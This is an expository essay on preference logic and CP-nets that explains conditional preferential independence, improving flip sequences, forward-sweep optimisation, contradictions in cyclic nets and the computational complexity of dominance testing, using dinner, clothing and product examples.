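The argument uses the combination b₁c₂, so it works only if that combination is possible. Suppose a restaurant serves fish soup only before meat and vegetable soup only before fish. Each soup then determines the main course, and vice versa, so wine is trivially independent of the main course given the soup, and of the soup given the main course. Yet a diner may prefer white wine with one set menu and red with the other. The corresponding rule in probability fails for the same reason. If one switch controls three lamps, seeing the third lamp adds no information about the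 first once the second has been seen, and seeing the second adds none once the third has been seen, but the two together are informative about the first.

Together, these two rules imply that if two sets of features are each preferentially independent of the rest, so is their intersection. Beveridge and Calaway credit this result to Bradley, Hodge and Kilgour. For example, if {soup, wine} is independent of the main course and {soup, main course} is independent of wine, then soup is independent of both wine and the main course.

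Preferences differ most from probabilities in the last row of the table. Two features can each be independent of everything else while the pair is not. Brafman and colleagues imagine a traveller who cares more about the length of a journey than about the airline if they have a talk to give the next day, and less otherwise. The traveller may always prefer a shorter journey to a longer one and a good airline to a bad one. But whether they prefer a short journey with a bad airline to a long one with a good airline depends on the talk. According to *Cubic Preferences and the Character Admissibility Problem* (2018), the independent sets of features may therefore not be closed under set operations other than intersection, although a theorem of Gorman's gives closure under more operations when the features vary continuously.

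Choices from menus are different. In *Separable choices*, Carpentiere, Giarlotta and colleagues (2025) consider menus that list the available values of each feature separately, so a chooser can combine any listed journey with any listed airline. If someone always picks exactly one combination, and the value they pick for each feature depends only on the values available for that feature, then the values they pick for any group of features depend only on what is available in that group. Such a chooser can have the short journey and the good airline whenever both are listed, so they never have to give up one for the other.

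Decomposition would let us drop C from "A is independent of {B, C}" and conclude that A is independent of B without fixing C. With probabilities, we can do this by averaging over the values of C. A preference order ranks only complete outcomes, in which C has a value, and gives no way to average over C.

### Independence and preference statements

A ceteris paribus statement and a claim of independence give different information. The statement "with fish soup I prefer white wine to red" gives the direction of preference for one pair of wines in one context. It does not rank rosé or apply to dinners with vegetable soup. The claim "my preference between white and red depends only on the soup" covers every dinner but does not give any direction. If we ignore ties, it allows four possibilities: white with both soups, red with both, white with fish soup and red with vegetable soup, or the reverse.

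The *parents* of a feature are the other features that can affect how its values are ranked. Suppose a diner strictly ranks the wines, all else being equal, for every combination of values of wine's parents. These rankings also imply that wine is conditionally preferentially independent of all the remaining features given its parents.

To prove this, take any assignment u to the parents and any two wines w and w′. One of them, say w, is higher in the ranking for u. Because the ranking holds all else being equal, wuy ≻ w′uy for every assignment y to the remaining features. The preference between the two wines is therefore the same for every y, as the definition requires.

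To establish independence for a pair of wines, the diner has to say either that one is strictly better or that the two are equally good, all else being equal. If the diner says only that white is *at least as good as* red with fish soup, white may be better when the main course is meat and equally good when it is fish, so the preference between the wines may still depend on the main course.

Boutilier and colleagues use this connection to ask the user fewer questions. They first ask which features can affect the ranking of a given feature's values, and then ask for a ranking under each combination of values of those parent features. With twenty two-valued features, a feature with two parents needs only 4 statements, whereas without any independence it might need one for each of the 2¹⁹ = 524,288 combinations of the other features. A feature with more than two values needs more statements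 per combination, but ranking three wines takes only two, since the comparison between the best and the worst follows by transitivity.

A user who names too many parents will have to answer more questions, but the answers will still be correct, because independence still holds when we add features to the condition. Naming too few is more serious, because the user may then have no single ranking to give. Each feature has a unique smallest set of parents. For example, if the preference over wines depends only on the soup and the dessert, and also only on the soup and the main course, then it depends only on the soup.

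### Names and origins

Decision analysts, following Keeney and Raiffa's 1976 book, use the term "preferential independence", while economists speak of separability. In current usage, a group of goods is *weakly separable* if a consumer's ranking of combinations within the group does not depend on the quantities of goods outside it, which is preferential independence of the group. *Additive separability* is the stronger condition that the consumer's value function is a sum with one term for each group. It is also easier to test. According to *The Empirical Content of Revealed Preference in High Dimensions* (2026), the conditions that purchases must meet under additive separability are linear, while nobody knows an efficient test for weak separability.

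Authors do not use these terms consistently, however. Fishburn and Wakker (1995), in *The Invention of the Independence Condition for Preferences*, use "weak separability" for the independence of each single good. *Closure Properties of Independence Concepts for Continuous Utilities* uses it for another condition, separate from preference independence. *Mutual preferential independence* means that every set of features is independent of the rest. Fishburn and Wakker list "strong separability", "coordinate independence" and their own "conjoint independence" as other names for it.

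Fishburn and Wakker trace the idea to consumer theory in the 1940s. They identify a 1943 paper by Sono as probably the first publication to define the separability of a group of goods. The paper was in Japanese and became widely known only after an English translation appeared in 1961. Wassily Leontief introduced the idea independently in 1947. Paul Samuelson had reached a closely related condition in his 1940 doctoral dissertation, which he published in 1947. These economists worked with quantities and derivatives rather than lists of values. In a typical version, the amount of one good that makes up for a small loss of another must not depend on how much the consumer has of any third good.

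Irving Fisher used the independence of single goods as early as 1927, but Fishburn and Wakker consider this too weak to count as an early form of the idea. They show that it amounts to a monotonicity condition, under which each good has its own ranking of amounts and a bundle that is better in some goods and worse in none is better overall.

### What independence does not settle

Monotonicity leaves some outcomes unranked even in the simplest case, as with the job seeker's choice between high pay and short hours. Suppose there are two features, A and B, each preferentially independent of the other, and a person prefers a₁ to a₂ and b₁ to b₂. Then a₁b₁ is the best outcome and a₂b₂ the worst, but either order of a₁b₂ and a₂b₁ is consistent with these preferences and the independence conditions.

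The open pair matters when, for example, a computer buyer cannot afford both the better processor and the better operating system and must choose between them. Brafman and colleagues therefore let the buyer add a different kind of statement, that the processor is more important than the operating system. If A is the processor, this ranks a₁b₂ above a₂b₁. The number of pairs that need such extra information grows quickly with the number of features.

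## From single statements to an order over outcomes

Unconditional preferences alone could not rank the computer buyer's two compromises. Conditional preferences can leave far fewer pairs unranked, even though each statement covers fewer cases. Suppose the diner makes five statements about the three-feature dinner, each qualified by "all else being equal". One is that meat is better than fish as a main course. The other four give the better soup for each main course and the better wine for each soup, with the same preferences as before.

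Each of these statements compares only dinners that differ in one feature, but together they determine which dinner is preferred in 27 of the 28 pairs. If the diner had preferred meat, fish soup and white wine regardless of the rest of the dinner, the three statements would have determined the preference in only 19 pairs.

### Arranging the statements in a CP-net

Boutilier and colleagues arrange statements like these in a *CP-net* (conditional preference network), which consists of a directed graph and a set of tables. The graph has a node for each feature and an arrow from each parent to each of its children. Each feature has a table with one row for each combination of its parents' values, and each row ranks the feature's own values from best to worst. The dinner's graph is a chain, main course → soup → wine, and its tables have five rows in all.

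| Feature | Parent | If the parent is | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| main course | none | | meat ≻ fish |
| soup | main course | meat | fish soup ≻ vegetable soup |
| soup | main course | fish | vegetable soup ≻ fish soup |
| wine | soup | fish soup | white ≻ red |
| wine | soup | vegetable soup | red ≻ white |

The rows here contain no ties, because ties between values can make a net contradictory. The dinner's net is also *acyclic*, which means that following its arrows never leads back to an earlier feature.

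To say what a net means, take a feature X with parents U, and let Y be all the remaining features. Suppose that the row for the parents' values u ranks x above x′. A preference order *satisfies* this row if

uxy ≻ ux′y for every assignment y to Y.

A preference order satisfies the net if it satisfies every row of every table. The net *entails* a comparison o ≻ o′ if o ≻ o′ holds in every order that satisfies the net. So if the diner's statements are compatible with both o ≻ o′ and o′ ≻ o, the net entails neither.

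Bienvenu and colleagues point out that von Wright's logic could already express every row. The graph adds nothing to the content of the rows, but it shows which features the preferences over each feature depend on, and most of the results below depend on its shape.

### Working out the order

The row for the main course ranks 4 pairs of dinners, and the other rows rank 2 each. Together they rank the 12 pairs that differ in a single feature. For the other 16 pairs, we have to combine statements using *improving flips*. An improving flip changes one feature to a value that the relevant row ranks higher, given the current values of that feature's parents.

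Start with fish, fish soup and red wine, which breaks every preference the diner has expressed, and improve it one feature at a time:

1. Change the wine to white, which is better with fish soup.
2. Change the soup to vegetable, which is better with fish.
3. Change the wine back to red, which is better with vegetable soup.
4. Change the main course to meat.
5. Change the soup back to fish soup, which is better with meat.
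6. Change the wine back to white.

The result is meat, fish soup and white wine, which no flip can improve. This sequence orders seven of the eight dinners. The eighth, meat with vegetable soup and white wine, is better than fish with vegetable soup and white wine (change the main course) and worse than meat with vegetable soup and red wine (change the wine). These two comparisons rank it against every other dinner except fish with vegetable soup and red wine.

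In the table, a dinner breaks a preference if the feature does not have its best value given the values of its parents.

| Place | Main course | Soup | Wine | Preferences broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | meat | fish soup | white | none |
| 2nd | meat | fish soup | red | wine |
| 3rd | meat | vegetable soup | red | soup |
| 4th or 5th | meat | vegetable soup | white | soup and wine |
| 4th or 5th | fish | vegetable soup | red | main course |
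| 6th | fish | vegetable soup | white | main course and wine |
| 7th | fish | fish soup | white | main course and soup |
| 8th | fish | fish soup | red | all three |

No sequence of flips connects the two dinners in the middle. Flips can't turn the meat dinner into the fish dinner, because the main course can only flip from fish to meat. The fish dinner already has the best soup for fish and the best wine for that soup, so its only possible flip is to meat. That flip leads to the dinner in 3rd place, which is already better than the meat dinner we were trying to reach.

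Exactly two strict rankings therefore satisfy the net, and they differ only in the order of the middle pair. If we allow ties, there is a third order, in which the two dinners are equally good. Brafman and colleagues work with orders that may leave pairs unranked, so the diner may also have no view about this pair. The net entails the same 27 comparisons whichever kind of order we use.

The unconditional diner, who always prefers meat, fish soup and white wine, also ranks 12 pairs directly, but 48 strict rankings satisfy that diner's three statements. The difference comes from how many flips can be chained together. The unconditional diner's sequences have at most three flips because each feature changes at most once. Once the wine is white, for example, changing it to red is never an improvement. For the conditional diner, each change of soup can make a change of wine an improvement again.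 The main course changes at most once, the soup at most twice and the wine at most three times, and the sequence above uses all six changes.

Conditional preferences don't always settle so much. Boutilier and colleagues also describe someone dressing for the evening who prefers a black jacket to a white one and black trousers to white ones. This person wants a red shirt if the jacket and trousers match, and a white shirt otherwise, since a red one would then be too flashy. The shirt has two parents, and flips settle 24 of the 28 pairs of outfits. The four open pairs all compare a black jacket and white trousers to a white jacket and black trousers, with various shirts, because nothing the person has said indicates whether the jacket or the trousers matter more.

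### Why flips are enough

The argument about the middle pair relied on the assumption that if no sequence of flips leads from one dinner to another, the net does not entail that the second is better. Boutilier and colleagues prove this as a theorem, along with two related ones.

**A flipping sequence implies a preference for its last outcome over its first.** If an improving flip leads from o to o′, some row ranks the new value above the old one, and everything else stays the same. By the definition of satisfaction, o′ ≻ o then holds in every order that satisfies the net. Because preference orders are transitive, the same is true of the last and first outcomes in a longer sequence. This argument works for any net, including those with cycles.

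Every acyclic net is satisfiable, meaning that at least one preference order satisfies it. We can construct such an order one feature at a time. An acyclic net has at least one feature without parents, because otherwise we could keep moving from parent to parent and, with finitely many features, would eventually return to one we had already visited. We choose a parentless feature and group the outcomes by its value, with the best value first. Within each group this feature is constant, so we can delete it and keep only the rows of its children's tables that match the group's value. This leaves an acyclic net with one feature fewer, and we order each group in the same way until no features remain.

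The resulting ranking satisfies every row. If two outcomes differ only in the chosen feature, they are in different groups, and the groups are in the right order. If they differ only in some other feature, they are in the same group, where the smaller net ranks them correctly.

For the dinner, this method puts all four meat dinners above all four fish dinners, which is one of the two strict rankings. The diner never claimed that every meat dinner is better than every fish dinner, so the ranking goes beyond the statements. This is harmless for some purposes, such as when a shop only wants to list its products in an order that does not contradict what the customer has said. For two products, it is enough to find a feature on which they differ although they agree on all its ancestors (its parents, their parents and so on). The net then does not entail that the product with the worse value of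 that feature is better, so the other one can go first. For the middle pair, this test allows the meat dinner to go first, but it does not show that the fish dinner could go first too.

In an acyclic net, every entailed preference has a flipping sequence. The proof uses a graph with an arrow from each outcome to every outcome that is one improving flip away. Yaman and desJardins (2012), in *More-or-Less CP-Networks*, observe that a ranking satisfies the net exactly when it is a topological sort of this graph, meaning a list of all the outcomes in which every arrow points to a higher-ranked one. This is because the rows of the tables compare only outcomes that are one flip apart.

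Now suppose that no sequence of improving flips leads from o to a different outcome o′. We add an arrow from o′ to o, as if that were an improving flip too. The original graph has no loops, because some ranking satisfies the net and every flip moves up in that ranking. The new arrow could complete a loop only if a sequence of flips led from o to o′, and none does. The new graph is therefore finite and has no loops, so it has a topological sort. This gives a ranking that satisfies the net and puts o above o′, so the net does not entail o′ ≻ o.

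*The Computational Complexity of Dominance and Consistency in CP-Nets* (Goldsmith, Lang and colleagues, 2014) defines dominance through improving sequences rather than preference orders. One outcome *dominates* another if an improving sequence leads to it from the other. The theorems show that for acyclic nets this gives the same comparisons as entailment. The equivalence is useful because a single sequence of flips can prove that one outcome is preferred to another, without a check of every possible ranking of the outcomes. Such a sequence is easy to verify, but finding it can take a long time.

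### Finding the best outcome

Finding the best outcome in an acyclic net is much easier than comparing two given outcomes. Boutilier and colleagues' method, the *forward sweep*, goes through the features in an order that puts parents before children and assigns each feature its best value given its parents' values. For the dinner, the sweep gives meat, then fish soup because the main course is meat, then white wine because the soup is fish.

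The method also works if some features already have fixed values, in which case the sweep skips them:

- If the kitchen has only fish, the best dinner is fish with vegetable soup and red wine.
- If the only soup left is vegetable, it is meat with vegetable soup and red wine.
- If the only wine left is red, it is meat with fish soup and red wine.

We can prove that the sweep is right by starting from any other outcome with the same fixed values, going through its features in the same order, and changing each free feature to its best value given its parents. Each change is an improving flip. Parents reach their final values before their children do, so we end up with the same outcome wherever we started. That outcome is therefore better than every other outcome with those fixed values, in every order that satisfies the net. For the same reason, an acyclic net always has a single best outcome,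 even if it doesn't determine the order of many other pairs.

Domshlak and others applied the sweep to documents that rearrange themselves. Boutilier and colleagues give the example of a physician who specifies how a medical record should look. Its six parts are a CT image, an X-ray, a graph of muscle activity and a set of notes from 2002, and an X-ray and notes from 2001. The CT image can be hidden, shown whole or enlarged in one of four places, and the other parts have two or three options each, so there are 432 possible layouts. By default the physician prefers to hide the CT image, so the sweep shows the newer X-ray segmented, with its regions marked out, and hides the newer notes. If a reader then enlarges the top right of the CT image, that choice is fixed, and a new sweep replaces the segmented X-ray with the plain one and shows a summary of the notes. Each sweep takes at most six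 steps.

The sweep can handle only restrictions that fix values. A restaurant may instead rule out combinations, for example by offering only set menus. If the two remaining menus are meat with vegetable soup and white wine, and fish with vegetable soup and red wine, the net does not determine which one the waiter should recommend.

### Why parents take priority over their children

When the only wine left is red, the sweep still chooses fish soup, even though the diner thinks that red wine goes with vegetable soup and white wine with fish soup. The ranking of the soups does not depend on the wine. With meat, fish soup is better than vegetable soup "all else being equal", and "all else" includes the wine. A dinner of meat, fish soup and red wine is therefore better than one of meat, vegetable soup and red wine, although red wine suits only the vegetable soup.

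The same thing happens for any parent and child. Suppose that X is a parent of Y, that x is better than x′, that y is the best value of Y given x, and that y′ is the best value given x′. Keep all the other features fixed. The outcome xy′ breaks only the preference over Y, and the outcome x′y′ breaks only the preference over X. But these two outcomes differ only in X, and x is better than x′ all else being equal, so

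xy′ ≻ x′y′.

Breaking the parent's preference is therefore worse than breaking the child's. Boutilier and colleagues called this surprising when they introduced CP-nets in 1999, because none of the statements is about importance. It follows from the ceteris paribus reading of the statement about X, which holds y′ fixed while X changes, although y′ is the preferred value of Y under x′ and the less preferred one under x. The change from x′ to x must be an improvement even though it leaves Y with its less preferred value.

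A parent also outweighs all of its children together. Suppose the wine, like the soup, depended directly on the main course, with white best for meat and red best for fish. Meat with vegetable soup and red wine would then break two preferences, and fish with the same soup and wine only one. The meat dinner would still be better, because the two dinners would differ only in the main course. The same principle holds for numerical preferences. Boutilier, Bacchus and Brafman (2013) prove in *UCP-Networks* that a sum of terms, one for each feature and its parents, fits an acyclic graph exactly when every feature "dominates its children". This means that the gain from a better value of a parent is always at least as large as the total loss it causes in its children's terms.

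In the actual dinner net, wine is a grandchild of the main course, and the priority is weaker there. The fish dinner in the middle of the ranking breaks only the preference over the main course. Correcting the main course makes the soup wrong, correcting the soup then makes the wine wrong, and correcting the wine leaves nothing wrong. The single fault moves down the chain and then disappears, so one fault at the top is worse than one fault anywhere below it. But the fault in the main course never turns into faults in both soup and wine, so the net doesn't rank the middle pair. In their 1999 paper, Boutilier and colleagues follow a fault through a larger net with eight features, where the chain divides into two branches. There, a single fault at the top is worse than one fault in each branch, but the net doesn't rank it against two successive faults in the same branch.

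This does not mean that the main course is more important than the wine in every sense. One feature is usually called more important than another if, with all other features fixed, a better value of the first makes up for any loss on the second. *Constrained Optimization with Qualitative Preferences* (2021) considers acyclic nets in which a change in a parent reverses the child's ranking, and shows that each parent is more important than its children in this sense, but not always more important than its grandchildren. With fish soup fixed, meat with red wine is better than fish with white wine, even though red wine is wrong for the soup. With vegetable soup fixed, the net does not rank meat with white wine against fish with red wine, which are the middle pair.

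Features with three or more values can have even less obvious consequences. Suppose a diner ranks the main courses as meat ≻ pasta and prefers red wine with both. Then the two features are independent, and the diner might rank meat with white wine above or below pasta with red wine. Now the restaurant adds fish, which the diner ranks between meat and pasta and prefers with white wine. Pasta with red is worse than fish with red, which is worse than fish with white, which is worse than meat with white. The statements about fish therefore imply that the diner prefers meat with white to pasta with red, though neither dinner includes fish. Boutilier and colleagues' 1999 paper uses a net with the same structure to show that a search for a flipping sequence fails if it jumps straight from the worst value to the best.

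### Whether speakers mean it

Kaci and Prade (2007), in *Relaxing Ceteris Paribus Preferences with Partially Ordered Priorities*, find the use of the ceteris paribus principle in CP-nets "too global and systematic". *Mastering the Processing of Preferences by Using Symbolic Priorities in Possibilistic Logic* describes the preferences that the principle adds as debatable, because the user never stated them and the principle favours parents "quite arbitrarily". It describes an alternative that uses a logic in which each preference carries a symbol for its priority, and the symbols need not be ordered at first. Adding an explicit constraint that breaking a parent's preference is worse than breaking a child's recovers the order of the CP-net, so a user who rejects this priority can leave the constraint out.

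A defender of CP-nets can reply that the diner did state this preference. "With meat, fish soup is better than vegetable soup, all else being equal" covers the case where both dinners come with red wine. If the diner would rather have vegetable soup when there is only red wine, the statement is false and the logic is not at fault. The reply is right about what the statement means, but it assumes that people who say they prefer fish soup have considered having it with the wrong wine. It seems more likely that they imagine each soup with the wine that suits it.

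Suppose, then, that all we know is that the main course is meat, that the diner's favourite dinner is fish soup with white wine, and that red wine is better with vegetable soup. Three strict rankings of the four dinners fit this description:

- fish soup with white ≻ fish soup with red ≻ vegetable soup with red ≻ vegetable soup with white
- fish soup with white ≻ vegetable soup with red ≻ fish soup with red ≻ vegetable soup with white
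- fish soup with white ≻ vegetable soup with red ≻ vegetable soup with white ≻ fish soup with red

The CP-net allows only the first of these rankings. A diner with either of the others could sincerely say "I prefer fish soup, and I like white wine with it and red with vegetable soup". A program that stored these remarks as a CP-net would recommend the right dinner as long as there was white wine. Once the white wine ran out, the program would recommend fish soup with red wine to someone who would rather have vegetable soup with red wine.

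Sometimes the speaker does not intend this priority. Goldsmith and colleagues describe a diner who wants the wine and the main course to match, with red for meat and white for fish. No acyclic net captures this preference, because one of the two features would have no parents, and one of its values would have to be better whatever the other feature was. If that value were meat, for example, meat with white wine would have to be better than fish with white wine, the reverse of what the diner wants. Expressing the preference takes a net in which each feature is a parent of the other.

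How much this matters depends on how often people's preferences fit an acyclic net. Any ranking that satisfies such a net must have at least one feature that is independent of all the others. With five two-valued features, at most about one random ranking in 6,500 has such a feature. But people's preferences aren't random, and Boutilier and colleagues report that in most of the areas they worked on, they had difficulty coming up with reasonable cyclic nets. Their explanation is that a cycle makes all its features equally important, which is unusual. Their evidence comes from designing nets, though, and designers who think in terms of parents and children may be more comfortable than diners with giving parents priority.

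An interviewer can guard against the problem by asking about a mismatch. After learning that the diner prefers fish soup and that the wine depends on the soup, the interviewer can ask, "If there were only red wine, would you still want the fish soup?" If the answer is no, the ranking of the soups depends on the wine as well. Boutilier and colleagues discuss merging the two features into one as a remedy, so that the diner ranks the combinations of soup and wine directly for each main course. The merged feature can represent any of the three rankings above. But the diner has to rank four combinations instead of two soups and two wines, and the number grows quickly if more features have to be merged.

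## Contradictory statements and the cost of drawing conclusions

Some preference order always satisfies an acyclic CP-net. But the diner who wants the wine and the main course to match needs a cyclic net, in which each feature is a parent of the other. The definition of a CP-net allows cycles, but a cyclic net may have no preference order that satisfies it, because statements that look sensible one at a time can contradict one another.

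### When two features are each other's parents

The matching diner makes four statements, all else being equal. Red wine is better with meat, white wine is better with fish, meat is better with red wine, and fish is better with white wine. Together they rank both matching dinners (meat with red, fish with white) above both mismatched ones. They leave the order within each pair open, so four strict rankings satisfy the net. Both matching dinners are best outcomes, in the sense that no flip improves them. A waiter can use the net to avoid a mismatch, but not to choose the main course. The forward sweep can't help, because it has to start from a feature without parents and this net has none.

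Now suppose that a couple are choosing a sofa and cushions, each of which can be blue or grey. One partner answers the shop's questions about cushions and wants them to match the sofa. The other answers the questions about the sofa and wants it to stand out from the cushions. Either taste is reasonable, but if the shop stores the answers as the preferences of one customer, it gets

grey sofa, grey cushions ≺ blue sofa, grey cushions ≺ blue sofa, blue cushions ≺ grey sofa, blue cushions ≺ grey sofa, grey cushions.

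The four statements together imply that the first room is worse than itself, so no preference order satisfies the net. Goldsmith and colleagues use a net of this form to show that a net can be contradictory even if each of its tables is consistent. Any three of the four statements can be satisfied together, so a program that compared each new answer with the earlier ones separately would miss the contradiction. When the preferred value of each of two two-valued features depends on the other feature, each preference is either to match the other feature or to differ from it. This gives four possible nets, and the two in which one feature should match and the other should differ are contradictory.

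A contradictory net entails every comparison and its reverse, because no order satisfies it. Flips can still distinguish some outcomes. Suppose the couple add that a lamp is better than no lamp if the sofa and cushions are both grey, and say nothing about lamps in other rooms. Every room with a lamp then dominates every room without one, because flips can go round the circle to the grey room, add the lamp, and continue round to any other room. No room without a lamp dominates a room with one, because no flip removes a lamp.

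### When indifference causes a contradiction

If the tables contain ties, even an acyclic net can be contradictory. In an example from Boutilier and colleagues, A is the parent of B, and the speaker is indifferent between a and not-a, prefers b given a, and prefers not-b given not-a. A diner might say, for instance, "I don't mind whether we have meat or fish, but I like red wine with meat and white with fish." Few listeners would object. But read ceteris paribus, the remark implies

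meat with red ≻ meat with white ∼ fish with white ≻ fish with red ∼ meat with red.

The strict preferences come from the remark about wine, and the ties come from the indifference, which has to hold whichever wine is served. Together they again imply that meat with red wine is better than itself.

A set of comparisons between outcomes is contradictory exactly when some of them form a loop that includes a strict preference. If every loop consists only of ties and "at least as good" comparisons, we can treat the outcomes on each loop as equally good and rank the resulting groups in an order that respects the remaining comparisons. If the couple had said "at least as good" throughout, their four rooms would have tied.

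Boutilier and colleagues state that an acyclic net with indifference is satisfiable if, whenever two values of a feature are tied, each child's values have the same ranking under both, for any given values of the child's other parents. The ranking we constructed for acyclic nets sorts the outcomes into groups by the value of a parentless feature. If two of its values are tied, each outcome in one group is tied with its counterpart in the other, so both groups need the same internal ranking. For example, a diner can be indifferent between beef and lamb, prefer both to fish, and want red wine with either meat and white with fish.

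The diner who was indifferent between meat and fish did not meet this condition, and probably did not mean that they were equally good with the same wine. The more likely meaning is that meat with red is as good as fish with white, which is a comparison between dinners that differ in two features. Making the main course a parent of the wine also gives it a priority that the diner never intended. In the notation of Bienvenu and colleagues, the diner could instead say

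"the wine matches the main course" ▷ "the wine does not match the main course" ‖ F,

where F contains all the other features. This ranks the same dinners as the cyclic net for the matching diner. The diner can then add that the two matching dinners are equally good without causing a contradiction.

### Searching for a sequence of flips

To determine whether a satisfiable net entails that one outcome is better than another, we have to look for a sequence of improving flips from the worse outcome to the better one. With three features we can draw all the flips, but with twenty two-valued features there are more than ten million. A program that doesn't examine them all may make bad choices about which flip to try next.

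Suppose a diner's preference for soup depends on the main course, and the preference for wine depends on the soup. We can show that meat with vegetable soup and red wine is better than fish with fish soup and white wine by changing the soup first, then the wine, and finally the main course. Changing the fish to meat first is also an improvement, but it leads to the diner's favourite dinner, which no further change can improve.

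When each feature has at most one parent, Boutilier and colleagues can avoid such dead ends by working from the bottom up. Their algorithm repeats two steps:

1. Set aside any feature that already has its target value and has no children left in the net.
2. Among the remaining features, improve one that has no descendant that could itself be improved.

The answer is yes if the algorithm sets aside every feature, and no if it first reaches a point where no feature qualifies for the second step. The algorithm never has to undo a flip, because each feature in a tree is the only link between its descendants and the rest of the net. When none of its descendants can improve, the feature has to change before they can.

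This argument fails when a feature has two parents, as in the example of the jacket, trousers and shirt. Suppose we start from a white jacket, white trousers and a red shirt, and want to reach a black jacket, white trousers and a white shirt. We can change either the jacket or the trousers to black, and either change would make a white shirt better than a red one. But if we change the trousers, they can never go back to white, so a program that made this choice would have to return to the start and try the jacket.

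### How hard the search is

Computer scientists usually call a problem tractable if a program can solve it in *polynomial time*, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the input. NP contains the problems for which a program can check a proof of a "yes" answer in polynomial time. The hardest problems in NP are *NP-complete*, and most researchers believe they have no polynomial-time solution. *PSPACE* contains the problems that a program can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. The hardest of these, the *PSPACE-complete* problems, are at least as hard as anything in NP and probably harder.

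The table gives the results for testing whether one outcome dominates another when all features have two values.

| Graph of the net | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| tree (at most one parent each) | polynomial, at most quadratic in the number of features |
| polytree (no loops even if we ignore the direction of the arrows), with a fixed limit on the number of parents | polynomial |
| at most one directed path between any two features | NP-complete |
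| acyclic, with any number of paths | at least as hard as NP-complete problems, exact difficulty unknown in 2004 |
| cycles allowed | PSPACE-complete |

Boutilier and colleagues proved the first three results in 2004. Quadratic time for trees is the best possible for a program that writes out the flips, because some comparisons in a chain need a number of flips proportional to the square of the number of features. *Probabilistic Conditional Preference Networks* (2013) reduced the time to linear, which is possible only because a program can answer the question without listing the flips.

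The result for polytrees guarantees an improvement over exhaustive search only when there are many features. If no feature has more than k parents, the bound is 2²ᵏn²ᵏ⁺³ steps for n features, ignoring constant factors. With twenty features and at most two parents each, this is about 20 billion steps, while the whole graph of outcomes has only about ten million flips. With the same limit on parents, the bound falls below the number of flips at around 35 features.

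A net can have at most one directed path between any two features without being a polytree. For example, two parents may share the same two children. The problem is in NP for these nets because every yes answer has a short proof. In a sequence with no wasted flips, a feature changes only to reach its final value or to let one of its children change, so it changes at most once more than all its children together. Applied from the bottom of the net upward, this bound limits each feature's changes to the number of directed paths that start from it, counting the feature itself as a path of length zero. In a net with n features and at most one path between any two, no feature changes more than n times, so the whole sequence has at most n² flips. The proof that the problem is also NP-hard originally used features with up to six parents, and *Complexity Results for Preference Aggregation over (m)CP-nets*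 (2018) reduced this to three.

When there are many paths, the same reasoning gives a much weaker limit. If a feature has two children that share a child, there are two routes from the top of this diamond to the bottom, and ten diamonds joined end to end have 1,024 routes. Boutilier and colleagues cite a result by Domshlak that some comparisons in acyclic nets need a number of flips exponential in the number of features. The list of flips is then too long to be a short proof, and nobody has found a substitute that always works. However, Domshlak's result allows features to have any number of parents, and a feature with many parents needs an enormous table. The result therefore leaves open how long the sequences get, relative to the size of the net, when each feature has only a few parents.

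### Nets with cycles, and the question that remains open

Goldsmith and colleagues settled the general case in a paper first published in 2008, using a connection with planning. In a planning problem, a program has to get from one state of the world to another through a list of allowed actions, each with preconditions, such as "the door is open", and effects. An improving flip is an action with one effect, and its preconditions are the values of the parents. Boutilier and colleagues had already used this to turn questions about nets into planning problems. Goldsmith and colleagues turned planning problems into questions about nets, which was harder because planning actions can have several effects and need not cover every situation, while a CP-net changes one feature at a time and has a complete table for each.

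To reduce planning to dominance testing, the proof splits each action into steps that change one feature each, and adds a feature to record which action is in progress. It then gives each feature a partner. The partner changes according to the original rules, and once it has changed, it is an improvement for the feature to change to match. Planning was known to be PSPACE-complete, so testing dominance is too. Testing whether a net is contradictory is equally hard, because if we add an action that leads from the goal back to the start, the net contains a loop of improvements exactly when a plan exists.

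The result for dominance holds even for nets that are not contradictory. The nets in the proof have cycles in their graphs but no loops of preferences, like the matching diner's net, so the proof does not cover acyclic nets, though some later authors have taken it to. Their partner features also depend on every other feature. A full table for each would be exponentially large, so Goldsmith and colleagues describe the preferences with logical formulas instead. They left open whether the problems remain PSPACE-complete when each feature has only a few parents, the case that matters most for a questionnaire.

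In 2018, *Complexity Results for Preference Aggregation over (m)CP-nets* stated that it was still unknown whether the problem for acyclic nets is in NP when there are very many paths, or how hard it is when features have more than two values. The question about NP appears to be still open in 2026. Fargier and Mengin (2021), in *A Knowledge Compilation Map for Conditional Preference Statements-based Languages*, added that it is also NP-hard to test whether an acyclic net leaves a pair of outcomes unranked.

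### Deciding which outcome may go first

A shop can list its products in an order that doesn't contradict the customer's preferences, even if it doesn't know that the customer prefers each one to the next. Boutilier and colleagues call the question of whether outcome o may be ranked above outcome o′ an *ordering query*, and say that such queries are easy to answer for acyclic nets.

Strictly speaking, this is true only of a weaker question. A net allows o above o′ exactly when it does not entail o′ ≻ o, so a program that always answered ordering queries correctly could also test dominance. The earlier test, which compares two outcomes on a feature whose ancestors have the same values in both, is easy because it takes a number of steps proportional to the number of features. It can miss an allowed order, as it did for the two dinners that the net leaves unranked, but it confirms at least one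 of the two orders for any two different outcomes.

Checking each pair separately is not enough to sort a long list, because three orders that are each allowed might form a loop. A simple way to avoid this is to put the features in a fixed sequence, with parents before children, and compare any two products on the first feature in which they differ. The product with the better value, given the parents, goes first. This gives the same ranking as the construction for acyclic nets, so it can't contradict the customer's statements. Sorting 1,000 products with twenty features this way takes around 200,000 steps. Boutilier and colleagues' method compares every pair and takes about 20 million steps, which is still manageable.

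Fargier and Mengin extend the result to more general statements, including some sets with cycles, as long as the statements are compatible with a ranking that goes through the features a few at a time in this way. But checking whether a set of statements has this property is coNP-complete, which means it is as hard as an NP-complete problem with "yes" and "no" exchanged.

The faster method is also enough for recommending one product. The customer's statements can't imply that anything else in the shop is better than the product at the top of the list, although other products may be equally defensible choices. The shop needs the slower test if it wants to hide every product that is worse than another one in stock, or to tell the customer that one product is better than another based on what they said.

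## Trade-offs that the statements leave open

Even the slower test, which finds every comparison that a customer's statements imply, often ranks few of the available options when the customer has to compromise. Suppose a laptop has ten optional upgrades at £50 each, and a buyer prefers having each upgrade to not having it, all else being equal. The best laptop has all ten. If the buyer has only £250 to spend on upgrades, they can choose any five. That gives 252 possible laptops, and the ten statements do not rank any two of them.

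### How many pairs stay open

Suppose there are n features with two values each, all independent of one another, and call the preferred value of each feature its good value. The statements entail that one outcome is better than another exactly when the first has the good value on every feature where the second does, and on at least one more.

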